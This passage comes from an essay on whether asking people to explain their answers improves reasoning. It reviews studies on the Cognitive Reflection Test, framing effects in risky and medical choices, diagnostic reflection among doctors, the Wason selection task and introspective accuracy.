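The debiasing training is better evidence that extra time on the test isn't essential. Trained participants in the 2020 experiment spent only five seconds longer on the CRT-2 than the neutral writing group, yet their gain was at least as large as that of people who explained every answer. People can evidently avoid these mistakes at nearly normal speed if they know what to look for. But the training took about three minutes longer than the neutral writing task, so this doesn't show that untrained people could manage without extra time.

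A stricter test would include a group that spends just as long on each question without giving reasons, perhaps by copying it out word for word. If copying improved scores as much as explaining, careful reading would account for the whole benefit. Neither experiment had such a group, nor did most of the medical experiments.

### Thinking aloud is not the same as explaining

Explaining an answer also involves putting thoughts into words. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that doing this without being asked for reasons generally doesn't help. On their account, a person who merely says what is already on her mind thinks much as she would in silence. Speaking changes her thinking only when the instructions call for information she would not otherwise have attended to.

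Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this in 2011 by combining 94 studies. According to the review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019), they found that people who only spoke their thoughts aloud performed no differently on average. People who had to supply something more, such as an explanation of their thinking, did better.

This is the broadest evidence for asking for explanations, because it covers far more than two sets of puzzles. But not all the studies in which people did better tested a bare request, since some of the instructions may have asked for other kinds of information. According to the same review, even plain thinking aloud may affect performance on some tasks.

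Ericsson and Simon's argument also implies that if explaining helps by drawing attention to something new, it shouldn't help a person who can explain her answer with what she already has in mind.

### Do correct answers come from reflection?

Thinking aloud usually doesn't affect performance, so researchers can use it to find out how people reach their answers. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, did this with a ten-question verbal version of the CRT, which includes the question about the race. They tested 99 people on an American university campus, 47 of whom thought aloud, and then 102 people online, all of whom thought aloud. The instructions told people not to try to explain what they were saying.

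On campus, people who thought aloud scored about the same as those who worked in silence, although an experiment of that size could have detected only a fairly large difference. Raters then listened to the recordings and counted an answer as reflective if the person reconsidered a first response or gave a reason for or against any response.

| | Campus | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that involved reflection | 80.2% | 68.5% |
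| Tempting wrong answers that involved reflection | 28.5% | 24.2% |

Most correct answers followed some reflection and most tempting errors did not, which gives some hope that making people reflect would improve their answers. But between a fifth and a third of the correct answers came without reflection, as De Neys would expect if people can have the right intuition from the start. And about a quarter of the tempting errors persisted despite reflection. One person wanted to say "first", hesitated, and still said "first". Asking such a person for a reason might only make them hesitate longer before giving the same answer.

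Reflection seems less closely tied to success on arithmetic puzzles. Byrd and colleagues cite a 2017 think-aloud study of the original CRT by Szaszi and colleagues. In that study, 77 per cent of correct responses began with the correct answer, and people reflected on their first response in 39 per cent of tempting errors. These results fit the small gain from justification in the 2022 experiment, where three of the five questions came from the original CRT.

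These percentages don't measure how much a prompt would help. People who reflect without being asked may be better reasoners anyway, and the raters on campus agreed only moderately about what counted as reflection. Their definition also included giving any reason at all, which everyone who complies with a justification prompt does. A prompt could therefore make every answer "reflective" without making more of them correct.

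In a blog post, *What good is reflective reasoning?*, Byrd quotes an online comment about the bat-and-ball problem. The commenter insisted that people who answered five cents hadn't thought the problem through, and listed nine possible prices for the ball, from one cent to nine, each with a bat price that brought the total to $1.10. The commenter checked every total but never the difference, which is exactly a dollar only when the ball costs five cents. Byrd warns against making too much of comments on the internet, but this person had plainly put in more effort than most people who get the answer right.

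## Does giving reasons protect choices from the wording of the options?

In a few early experiments, people who gave reasons for their choices were less swayed by the wording of the options (the framing effect). A broader experiment, with seven problems instead of one or two, found no sign of a benefit.

Unlike puzzles and diagnoses, these problems have no correct choice. Researchers can't count errors, so they usually give each wording to a separate group and compare how many people choose each option. If giving reasons protects people from the wording, the gap between the groups should shrink.

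### The same 600 lives, described twice

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. Participants imagine that the United States expects an unusual "Asian disease" to kill 600 people, and they choose between two programmes to fight it, one with a certain outcome and one that is a gamble.

| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will |
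| "Die" | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will |

If a programme saves 200 of the 600 people, the other 400 die, so the two certain options have the same outcome. Both gambles offer a one-third chance that everyone lives and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies, which leaves 200 survivors on average, as many as the certain option. People may reasonably prefer the certain option or the gamble, but they should prefer the same one in both versions. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) reports that in the original experiment, 72 per cent chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 78 per cent chose the gamble in the "die" version.

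Later experiments usually find a smaller gap. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63 per cent of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41 per cent when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect with prospect theory. On this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose that *x* lives have a value of *x* to the power 0.88, an exponent that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option wins. But 400 certain deaths weigh about 195, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths weighs about 186, so the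 gamble now seems less bad. (This simplified calculation leaves out the theory's adjustment of probabilities and the extra weight it gives to losses.)

Some readers may also take the two versions to mean different things. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* cites an experiment in which the usual effect appeared only among people who read "200" as "at least 200" and "400" as "at least 400". These people had a good reason to choose differently between the versions, because more than 200 people could survive in one and more than 400 could die in the other.

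### Early experiments that seemed to show a benefit

Miller and Fagley (1991) gave people the disease problem and some choices between money gambles, and asked half of them for a rationale. They reported that the wording significantly affected choices only among people who weren't asked for one. However, LeBoeuf and Shafir point out in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003) that only two of the problems showed a framing effect without a rationale, so there was little for a rationale to reduce. Another problem showed the effect only when people gave one.

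Takemura got different results in two experiments. In the one published in 1994, the framing effect disappeared among people who wrote a justification. In the one published in 1993, 54 per cent of those who justified their choice took the gamble in the gain version and 81 per cent took it in the loss version. Takemura didn't count this as a framing effect, because most people preferred the gamble in both versions. LeBoeuf and Shafir disagree, and they are surely right, since the wording still shifted choices by 27 percentage points. That is more than the average gap in Kühberger's meta-analysis, where most people presumably gave no reasons.

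Sieck and Yates (1997) had students write why their choice was the smart thing to do before they made it. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, reports that writing first removed the effect of the options' wording in a problem about a disease but not in a second problem about a scholarship. Students who chose first, expecting to write about their choice afterwards, still showed the effect in the disease problem.

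This was also far more than a quick request for reasons, since the students had to consider a problem for 50 minutes before choosing, according to LeBoeuf and Shafir. Still, the certain option was 18 points more popular in the gain version of the disease problem, which isn't far below the usual gap. The 50 minutes may also have weakened the effect simply by distracting students from the original wording.

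### Seven problems and a short request

LeBoeuf and Shafir gave framing problems to 365 students at Princeton. Half had to choose and "briefly" explain why, while the others only chose. The seven problems included the disease problem, a choice between two politicians, and whether to buy a $20 theatre ticket after losing either a $20 note or a $20 ticket.

The wording affected choices in all seven problems. In the disease problem, 28 per cent took the gamble in the "saved" version and 68 per cent in the "die" version. In the ticket problem, 83 per cent would buy a ticket after losing the money, compared with 63 per cent after losing a ticket.

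Asking for reasons did not significantly reduce the framing effect in any problem, and it significantly increased the effect in one, a choice of cancer treatment. In that problem, students who only chose showed no significant framing effect, while those who explained their choice showed a clear one. But the researchers ran 28 tests of whether factors such as wording and justification interacted, and chance alone would produce about one significant result among that many. The cancer-treatment result is therefore weak evidence that giving reasons does harm.

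The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because only about 40 to 90 students answered each problem under each combination of wording and request. A large benefit would probably have shown up in at least one of the seven problems.

The students also completed a questionnaire on need for cognition, which measures how much people seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Those who scored high were as susceptible to the wording as those who scored low. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* likewise reports that none of several measures of thinking style, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, predicted whether 190 students and 316 online workers would choose in line with the wording.

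LeBoeuf and Shafir did find a difference in a second experiment, in which 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. Among students with a high need for cognition, 79 per cent made the same choice both times, compared with 65 per cent of the others. Yet the wording of the version they saw first had influenced both groups equally. The more thoughtful students seem to have recognised the problem and matched their second answer to their first.

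The second experiment measured people's inclination to think (their "need for cognition") but didn't ask anyone for reasons, so it can't show that a justification prompt makes people more consistent. The advantage of people with a high need for cognition also depends on recognising the same problem in both versions. In another team's study, with a week between versions, they were no more consistent than others.

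### Reasons that follow the wording

A student who reads that 400 people will die under one programme can give a sincere and sensible reason for rejecting it: nobody should accept 400 certain deaths when there is a chance of losing no one. But she can't tell from the problem that she might have preferred that programme if it had been described as saving 200 people.

The bat-and-ball puzzle, by contrast, includes a condition that the tempting answer breaks, and the notes on the man back from Singapore include his sore calf. Someone who checks an answer against the puzzle or the notes can find the mistake. Framing problems are therefore a harder test of justification prompts than many diagnoses, though some diagnoses may be just as hard. The emergency physicians in Monick and Zhang's experiment ranked embolism higher when the case used textbook terms, and a doctor who sees only one write-up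 can't know that another would have pointed her toward a different diagnosis.

The wording also affects which reasons people think of. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes and colleagues, 2020), people listed their thoughts about a version of the disease problem before choosing. In the "saved" version, they listed an average of 1.18 more thoughts for the certain option than for the gamble. In the "die" version, the difference was 0.41.

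Wall and colleagues had more than 500 people argue for both options, but the wording still affected their choices: 71.4 per cent chose the certain option in the "saved" version, compared with 42.6 per cent in the "die" version. The wording had less effect when people argued first for the option it didn't favour. The odds of choosing the certain option were then only twice as high in the "saved" version as in the "die" version, compared with almost six times as high when people began with the favoured option. Since everyone had to list arguments, the experiment can't show whether listing them was better than just choosing. It does suggest that people should be prompted to argue against their first preference before arguing for it.

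### Surgery or radiation?

Medical choices have framing effects too. In a problem first published in 1982, people imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. In the mortality version, of 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died after one year and 66 after five. For radiation, the numbers are 0, 23 and 78. The survival version gives the same facts as 90, 68 and 34 survivors for surgery and 100, 77 and 22 for radiation. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) gave this problem to 150 students in Milan. Surgery was the choice of 81 per cent in the survival version and 20 per cent in the mortality version. The wording influenced medical students as well as others.

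Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, tested whether listing the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing reduces the effect of wording. They gave 102 undergraduates three treatment scenarios and had some of them make these lists. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three scenarios, while the students who made lists showed no framing effect in either of those two.

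Woodhead, whose supervisor was one of Almashat's co-authors, used much the same procedure with 63 younger and 61 older adults. The control group answered questions about stress, dental care and fitness so that they too spent time writing. The table gives the percentage who chose surgery in the two formats that produced framing effects.

| Age group and format | Control group: survival v. mortality wording | Gap | Listing group: survival v. mortality wording | Gap |
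|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, running totals | 68.8 v. 31.3 | 37.5 | 53.3 v. 31.3 | 22.0 |
| Younger, numbers for each period | 81.3 v. 43.8 | 37.5 | 66.7 v. 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Older, running totals | 53.3 v. 53.8 | −0.5 | 71.4 v. 26.7 | 44.7 |
| Older, numbers for each period | 71.4 v. 28.6 | 42.8 | 78.6 v. 38.5 | 40.1 |

Woodhead concluded that listing worked for the younger adults, because the wording no longer had a significant effect. But about half of the gap between the wordings remained, and with only about 16 people for each combination of wording and task, chance could easily explain the reduction. Almashat and colleagues had about 25 students per combination, so their result is uncertain for the same reason.

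Listing did not protect the older adults from framing effects, and in one format a framing effect appeared only among those who made lists. Woodhead noticed that they often relied on what had happened to friends or relatives instead of the figures in the scenario. For example, one wrote that radiation had been very painful for a neighbour.

Even if listing does work, it is closer to structured reflection than to a simple request for reasons, because the students had to write down what was wrong with the treatment they preferred and what was good about the other one. They were also choosing a treatment as imagined patients, not making a diagnosis. Surgery causes more deaths at first and fewer within five years, so either choice can be reasonable, and a smaller framing effect doesn't mean that people chose better.

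### Changing the description instead

Macchi and Zulato asked participants to explain their choices, and some explanations revealed a simple mistake. In the mortality version, people had added the running totals for surgery, 10 + 32 + 66, and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. One participant noticed that the total was impossible, but explaining the choice didn't lead them to reconsider, and they still chose radiation.

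The researchers then rewrote the mortality version to say that 10 patients die during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. With this wording, the framing effect disappeared. Addition errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because Woodhead's younger adults showed a framing effect even when they read separate numbers for each period.

The disease problem has a similar remedy. Kühberger describes an experiment in which the framing effect vanished when the certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". DeKay (2024) also reports that completing the certain option this way often eliminates the effect. Participants in these experiments did not need to give reasons, because the description already included the outcome that the usual versions leave out.

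This may explain why extra thought has mixed results. People who think longer about half a description may just become more attached to what it emphasises. Igou and Bless reported in 2007 that framing effects can grow when people think more about a problem. In *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect*, greater involvement also strengthened the effect in emotional choices but weakened it in rational ones.

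The apparent successes mostly came from small experiments, and several asked for much more than a sentence of explanation. Takemura's 1994 result is an exception, but the 1993 experiment contradicted it. A more promising prompt might ask people to restate each option in the opposite terms before choosing, so that someone who reads "400 people will die" has to write "200 people will live", but none of the experiments described here tested that.

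## Can explaining help someone who lacks the relevant knowledge?

If reflection works by reminding doctors of facts they know but haven't used, it can't help those who never learned the facts. A doctor who doesn't know that a blood clot can travel from the leg to the lung might list her patient's sore calf as a finding that doesn't fit pneumonia and still not know what it means.

Explaining can sometimes help people fill gaps in their knowledge. They can work out new facts from old ones, so a student who knows that blood from the legs passes through the heart to the lungs might deduce where a loose clot would end up. A prompt can also lead someone to consult a textbook, as the students in Waechter and colleagues' study were free to do. But a doctor who has only the notes and her own memory will usually be limited by what she already knows.

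If the argument is right, a prompt to reflect should help people who have the relevant knowledge more than people who don't. Equal gains in both groups would count against the argument, as would no gain among knowledgeable people who had made mistakes. To test this, researchers have to measure people's knowledge separately from their performance after a prompt, which medical trials of reflection generally haven't done.

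### Knowing the rule and missing the answer

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) did so for statistical problems in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, with 1,706 people in the United States. One problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. To avoid this mistake, people need to know the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone.

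The researchers used an easier question to test whether people knew this rule. They told people that Sally owns a car, and asked them to rank how likely it was to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, and to be green with Bluetooth speakers. Nothing about Sally makes a wrong answer tempting, so people who ranked the combination last probably had some grasp of the rule.

Participants answered two easy questions for each of six rules. At least a day later, they attempted 12 harder problems, two for each rule. The researchers randomly gave participants different instructions, such as to give the first answer that came to mind or to reflect deeply before answering. They asked a control group only for its best answers.

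| Comparison | Correct answers to the harder problems | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Control group v. told to answer fast | 58.9% v. 52.2% | −6.7 |
| Control group v. told to reflect | 58.9% v. 61.6% | +2.7 |
| Control group v. offered a 50-cent bonus | 58.9% v. 60.6% | +1.7 |
| Lowest v. highest score on the Cognitive Reflection Test | 42.0% v. 70.4% | +28.4 |
| Neither v. both easy questions right for the matching rule | 26.5% v. 68.5% | +42.0 |

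Hurrying hurt performance more than twice as much as reflecting helped it. The benefit of reflecting was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in the others. It also shrank when the researchers adjusted for knowledge of the rules, because the people told to reflect happened to know slightly more.

Teaching people a rule would not necessarily raise their scores by the full 42 points, because people who know one rule tend to know others and to be better at tests in general. Those who got both easy questions right for some other rule also did better, by about 31 points on average. Still, when the researchers analysed both kinds of knowledge together, knowledge of the matching rule predicted success more than three times as strongly as knowledge of another rule picked at random.

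Lawson and colleagues then checked whether people who knew the matching rule gained more from the instruction to reflect, and the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the instruction helped so little overall that even if the whole benefit had gone to people who knew the rule, the difference would have been well within the margin of error.

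Some other results fit the argument better. Knowing the rule was associated with a larger advantage among people with high CRT scores than among those with low scores. However, some researchers think the CRT largely measures mathematical ability, and the pattern was even stronger for a test of numeracy, so it may only mean that people who are good with numbers apply rules better. Hurrying also seemed to do more harm to people who knew the rule, as one would expect if they needed time to use it, but this difference wasn't significant in the main analysis (p = 0.08).

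A large reward is probably a stronger reason to think than an instruction. Lawson and colleagues describe an experiment in Nairobi in which Enke and colleagues offered people about a month's salary for correct answers. People spent much longer on their answers but improved appreciably on only one of six tasks, the CRT, where accuracy rose from about 35 to 48 per cent. Most adults can do the arithmetic in the CRT's bat-and-ball puzzle but may not know the rules the other tasks require. This is a plausible explanation for the difference between tasks, though it came after the results.

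### Why the same case can be too easy or too hard

Researchers studying diagnosis have mostly compared people at different stages of training. In *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making*, Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues (2010) gave doctors and medical students complex and routine cases. The participants diagnosed some cases immediately, some after consciously thinking them through, and some after a period of distraction. The distraction tested "deliberation without attention", the theory that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them for a while.

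Mamede and Schmidt's later review reports that, in this experiment, reflection helped residents with complex cases and students with simple ones, but made students worse on complex cases. It gives the residents' gain as more than 35 per cent, presumably relative to their score without reflection.

The original article differs somewhat on the students. It attributes their improvement on simple cases to the period of distraction, and concludes only that conscious thought didn't help them on complex cases, not that it did harm. The two accounts agree about the doctors, so the benefit for experienced people on complex cases is the firmer result.

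The meta-analysis *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) gives limited support to the difference between doctors and students. It combines four sets of experiments on medical decisions, including this one. Compared with thinking consciously or answering at once, distraction appeared to make experts' decisions slightly worse (d = −0.14) and novices' slightly better (d = 0.24). Neither effect was significant on its own, but the difference between them was (p = 0.017). Conscious deliberation didn't consistently improve decisions. In one of the experiments, family doctors could think about difficult cases for as long as they liked, and took a median of seven seconds.

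It makes sense that the useful range would shift with experience. According to Schmidt and Mamede, students first use what they know about how the body works to explain each symptom separately. As they see more patients, they begin to store diseases as "illness scripts", which include both the symptoms of a disease and the circumstances in which it arises. An experienced doctor's script for pulmonary embolism would probably include a recent long flight. A student may know what an embolism is and still overlook the flight from Singapore.

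The made-up figures below show how this could produce the pattern in the review. Each row describes 100 cases.

| | Right at once | Wrong, but knows enough to correct it | Wrong, and doesn't know enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, simple cases | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Resident, complex cases | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Student, simple cases | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Student, complex cases | 15 | 5 | 80 |

Apart from lucky guesses, unaided reflection could add at most the number in the middle column. That number is high for residents on complex cases and for students on simple ones. As a doctor gains experience, cases move left across the columns, from those she can't solve, to those she can solve with some thought, to those she recognises at sight.

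Reflection might make a student less accurate, though the table doesn't show why. A student who goes through a complex case finding by finding will notice more details but may not know which of them matter. She can then build a plausible argument for a rare disease and give up a correct first guess. In the formula for a second look, this means she corrects few errors and may change several right answers to wrong ones.

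### Teaching doctors to tell similar diseases apart

Graber and colleagues studied 100 diagnostic errors. In one, a doctor took a patient's persistently high white blood cell count as a sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the cause was myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder. The researchers classified this as a reasoning error because the doctor had put too much weight on one finding. Mamede and colleagues point out that a doctor could know of the syndrome without knowing that it can cause a persistently high count. She would then have no reason to doubt that the count pointed to sepsis, and a reviewer would see only a bias.

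On this view, a bias misleads doctors mainly when they don't know the findings that would expose it. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues tested this in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020) with 91 second-year internal medicine residents from eight teaching hospitals in Brazil. Each resident practised on written cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, comparing the possible diagnoses and receiving feedback.

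A week later, the researchers tried to bias each resident towards either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. All the residents then diagnosed six new cases, of which three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six patients had something else. Residents counted as "immunised" if they had practised on the complaint later used to mislead them.

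| Mean score (0 to 1) | Immunised | Not immunised |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which the researchers tried to induce bias | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Other cases | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The immunised residents scored 0.16 higher on the misleading cases (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.27), but the difference on the other cases was not significant. The attempt to induce bias therefore lowered accuracy only among residents who had practised on the wrong complaint.

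This is a good comparison because every resident had practised comparing similar diseases. If a general habit of careful comparison protected doctors from bias, those who had practised on jaundice should also have resisted a misleading case of diarrhoea. They evidently needed to know about the particular diseases. This would also explain why, according to Schmidt and Mamede, courses that teach about reasoning and bias but not about diseases have had little or no effect on diagnosis.

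The practice may have worked partly by making the right diseases easier to recall, without teaching the residents much that was new. They had thought about several causes of diarrhoea or jaundice a week before the test, and the availability of these causes may have counteracted the availability of a wrong diagnosis.

Even the immunised residents averaged 0.40 out of 1. The commentary *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available* suggests that the persistence of errors may be the essential finding. It also points out that covering many common problems this way would take a lot of time and that doctors might need "boosters".

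The experiment on 62 Rotterdam residents provides further evidence, because Mamede and colleagues measured what each resident knew. After diagnosing the cases, the residents saw 24 findings for each disease, one at a time, and had at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to that disease. The researchers then divided the residents into two equal groups by how well they recognised the findings that separate similar diseases.

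On the four cases meant to mislead them, the more knowledgeable residents gave the biased diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 times for the less knowledgeable residents. Both groups spent about 79 seconds per case and had similar clinical experience, so neither time nor experience explains the difference. On cases not meant to mislead them, the two groups made this kind of error about equally often.

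The difference may still exaggerate how well knowledge protects against bias. The more knowledgeable residents made somewhat fewer of these errors on the misleading cases than on the others (0.35 against 0.52). Resistance to bias could explain equal figures, but not a lower one for the misleading cases, so chance probably widened the difference.

### If reflection fixed the error, what caused it?

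A lack of knowledge can't fully explain bias. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, second-year residents corrected some of their mistakes on misleading cases by reflecting, although nobody had taught them anything about the diseases since their first diagnosis. Apart from lucky guesses, those who corrected a diagnosis must already have known enough to get it right, so something else had stopped them from using that knowledge the first time.

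This is a strong objection to the view that all errors come from ignorance. It is a weaker objection to a more modest account, because people can know something well enough to use it in one situation but not in another. A doctor may connect a sore calf with embolism only when she has to write down what the soreness could mean. If the connection were stronger, she would make it as soon as she read the notes. On this account, she errs at first because the connection is weak and a recent case or a striking detail can easily override it.

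Because of the two-second limit in the Rotterdam test, a resident who needed ten seconds to remember that a finding belonged to a disease would count as less knowledgeable, along with one who had never learned it. Reflection could help only the first of these residents, so the test can't show how many of the biased errors were correctable. None of the experiments described here measured what each doctor could recall with and without time to think, and then prompted them to reflect on their diagnoses.

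### Knowledge that a prompt fails to reach

People who have the relevant knowledge can correct a wrong answer, but they often don't. In Lawson and colleagues' control group, people who had answered both easy questions correctly still got 31.5 per cent of the matching problems wrong. Some had probably guessed on the easy questions, but many must have known a rule and failed to use it. Reflection could have helped many of them, yet telling people to reflect raised overall accuracy by only 2.7 points.

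Daniel Kahneman suggested a reason in 2000, in a passage that Lawson and colleagues quote. People can fail to correct a wrong intuition because they don't know the relevant rule or because nothing in the problem brings it to mind. Someone told to reflect deeply on Linda may spend the time thinking about her politics, because the instruction doesn't include a reminder that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone.

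Only asking a doctor to explain a diagnosis of pneumonia has the same weakness, because it will probably remind her only of facts about pneumonia. Asking "What could cause both the chest pain and the sore calf?" is much more likely to remind her of embolism, but whoever writes that question has to suspect embolism already. Asking for findings that don't fit the diagnosis is a compromise, because it can make her notice the sore calf without anyone knowing in advance that it matters.

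A prompt can help a doctor who lacks the relevant knowledge only if it contains some of that knowledge, and a request to explain her diagnosis doesn't. Mamede and Schmidt report that checklists of medical content appear to improve diagnosis, while checklists about how to reason have shown little effect. For example, a checklist for breathlessness that names pulmonary embolism and its risk factors, including long flights, could help a doctor who never learned that flying raises the risk.

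## Does explaining an answer test it or merely defend it?

People can give sincere and sensible reasons for a wrong answer, and often feel sure of them. A doctor who mistakes a pulmonary embolism for pneumonia may gain nothing from explaining her diagnosis, even if she knows enough to recognise an embolism, because she can use all her knowledge to support that diagnosis. Explaining an answer sometimes exposes a mistake, but people mostly look for reasons that favour the answer they already have, unless someone asks for reasons against it.

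### Reasons for the wrong cards

The classic evidence comes from the selection task, a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In a typical version, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. People choose the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

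Only a card with an A and a number other than 3 would break the rule. The A could break it, and so could the 7, which might have an A on its back. The 3 can't break the rule, whatever is on its other side. Yet most people choose the A alone or the A and the 3, and few choose the A and the 7.

In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans asked people to write down why they had chosen each card. Evans recalls in *Deductive Reasoning* that they typically said they were looking for a 3 behind the A, or an A behind the 3, because that would make the rule true. This sounds like an honest account of a mistaken strategy, trying to confirm the rule instead of trying to refute it.

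But people give a different explanation when the rule contains a "not". Suppose the rule is that a card with a G on one side does not have a 4 on the other. Most people choose the G and the 4, which is correct, because a card with both would break the rule. They say they are trying to show that the rule is false. If they understood that they should look for exceptions, they should also have turned over the 7 in the first version. In both versions they simply choose the cards the rule mentions, a habit psychologists call matching bias.

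Wason and Evans proposed that people had picked the cards through a fast, unconscious process and then used slower, conscious reasoning to justify their choice. On this view, people who gave the correct explanation had understood the problem no better when they chose than people who gave the wrong one.

Evans and Wason (1976) gave different groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and they were generally confident that their reasoning was sound. The solutions couldn't all be right, so some people were confidently justifying a wrong one.

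They had some excuse, because the experimenters had vouched for the answer. A doctor explaining her own diagnosis has no such assurance, but a resident who receives a patient with another doctor's diagnosis is in a similar position. The orthopaedic residents in Chaves and colleagues' experiment initially accepted about a quarter of the wrong referral diagnoses, and many could probably have explained those diagnoses if asked. A confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is right, both for a colleague who reads it and for the doctor who wrote it.

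### Reasoning is harsher on unwelcome conclusions

Reasoning does more than justify choices people have already made. Evans describes experiments from 1983 in which he and two colleagues asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Another argument had the same form but concluded that some millionaires are not rich.

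| Share of people who judged the argument valid | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid arguments | 71% | 10% |

People accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones in both columns, so logic must have had some influence. But validity raised acceptance by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable and by only 18 points when it was believable. One interpretation is that people look for faults in an argument mainly when they dislike its conclusion.

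A doctor who has just diagnosed pneumonia finds pneumonia believable. If she reasons like the people in these experiments, she will examine the case for it less strictly than she would a colleague's case for a diagnosis she doubted. Asking her to explain the diagnosis doesn't make her stricter, but asking her to suppose it is wrong might.

Later research found that reflective thinking also has some effect on which cards people choose. Evans therefore combines the two views in *Reflections on reflection* (2019), proposing that people normally reason in support of their first intuition but sometimes intervene and replace it. This resembles Pennycook and colleagues' distinction between rationalizing and decoupling, and it leaves open how often a prompt leads to each.

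Rationalization may even be useful. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes it as acting first, then inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopting them. He argues that this may transfer information from the processes behind the action into beliefs that a person can reason with. An experienced doctor who wonders why she felt uneasy about a patient might learn from her intuition this way. But if the intuition is wrong, finding good reasons for it could turn a passing mistake into a settled belief.

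### Do people know how they reached an answer?

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people know little about the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour much as an observer would, by inferring a plausible cause.

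If this were true of all judgements, a doctor's explanation would reveal little about how she reached her diagnosis. But people can describe some of their choices quite accurately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. The options differed in nine respects, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they gave each. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reports.

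The correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 in one with films. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had looked at only the most important one. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their whole method correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

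Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature and only had to name it. Without them, the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for describing them accurately. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people apparently knew something about their choices that an outsider couldn't infer from seeing them.

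The results surprised specialists. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes, and none predicted more than 0.80. However, Morris and colleagues had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The homes also differed only in features listed on the screen, whereas nobody had told the shoppers that position might matter. Doctors probably fall between these two groups. A doctor can usually name the findings she relied on, but she may not realise that last week's patient made her think of pneumonia.

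A doctor can describe her reasoning accurately and still get the diagnosis wrong. If she diagnoses pneumonia without considering the patient's sore calf, listing what she did consider won't necessarily draw her attention to the omission, though a colleague who reads her reasons may notice it.

### Right answers that people can't yet explain

People can also be right without being able to explain why. In *The smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) gave people the bat-and-ball problem and asked them to answer immediately while keeping something else in mind, then again with time to think. Many of those who were right the second time had already been right the first time. They often struggled to justify the correct answer at first, but could justify it properly more often after deliberating.

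Deliberating helped these people understand and defend an answer that was already correct, without changing it. This could help a doctor persuade a colleague to order a scan, but it wouldn't make her diagnoses more accurate.

A prompt that works by exposing gaps in an explanation helps only if wrong answers are harder to justify than right ones. But people in the selection task easily justified wrong answers, while people who solved the bat-and-ball problem sometimes had no justification ready. If a doctor takes a weak explanation as a sign of error, she may give up a correct diagnosis that she had recognised from experience. This is less likely when she has time to deliberate, since people who deliberated were usually better at explaining their correct answers.

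### Reasoning meant for other people

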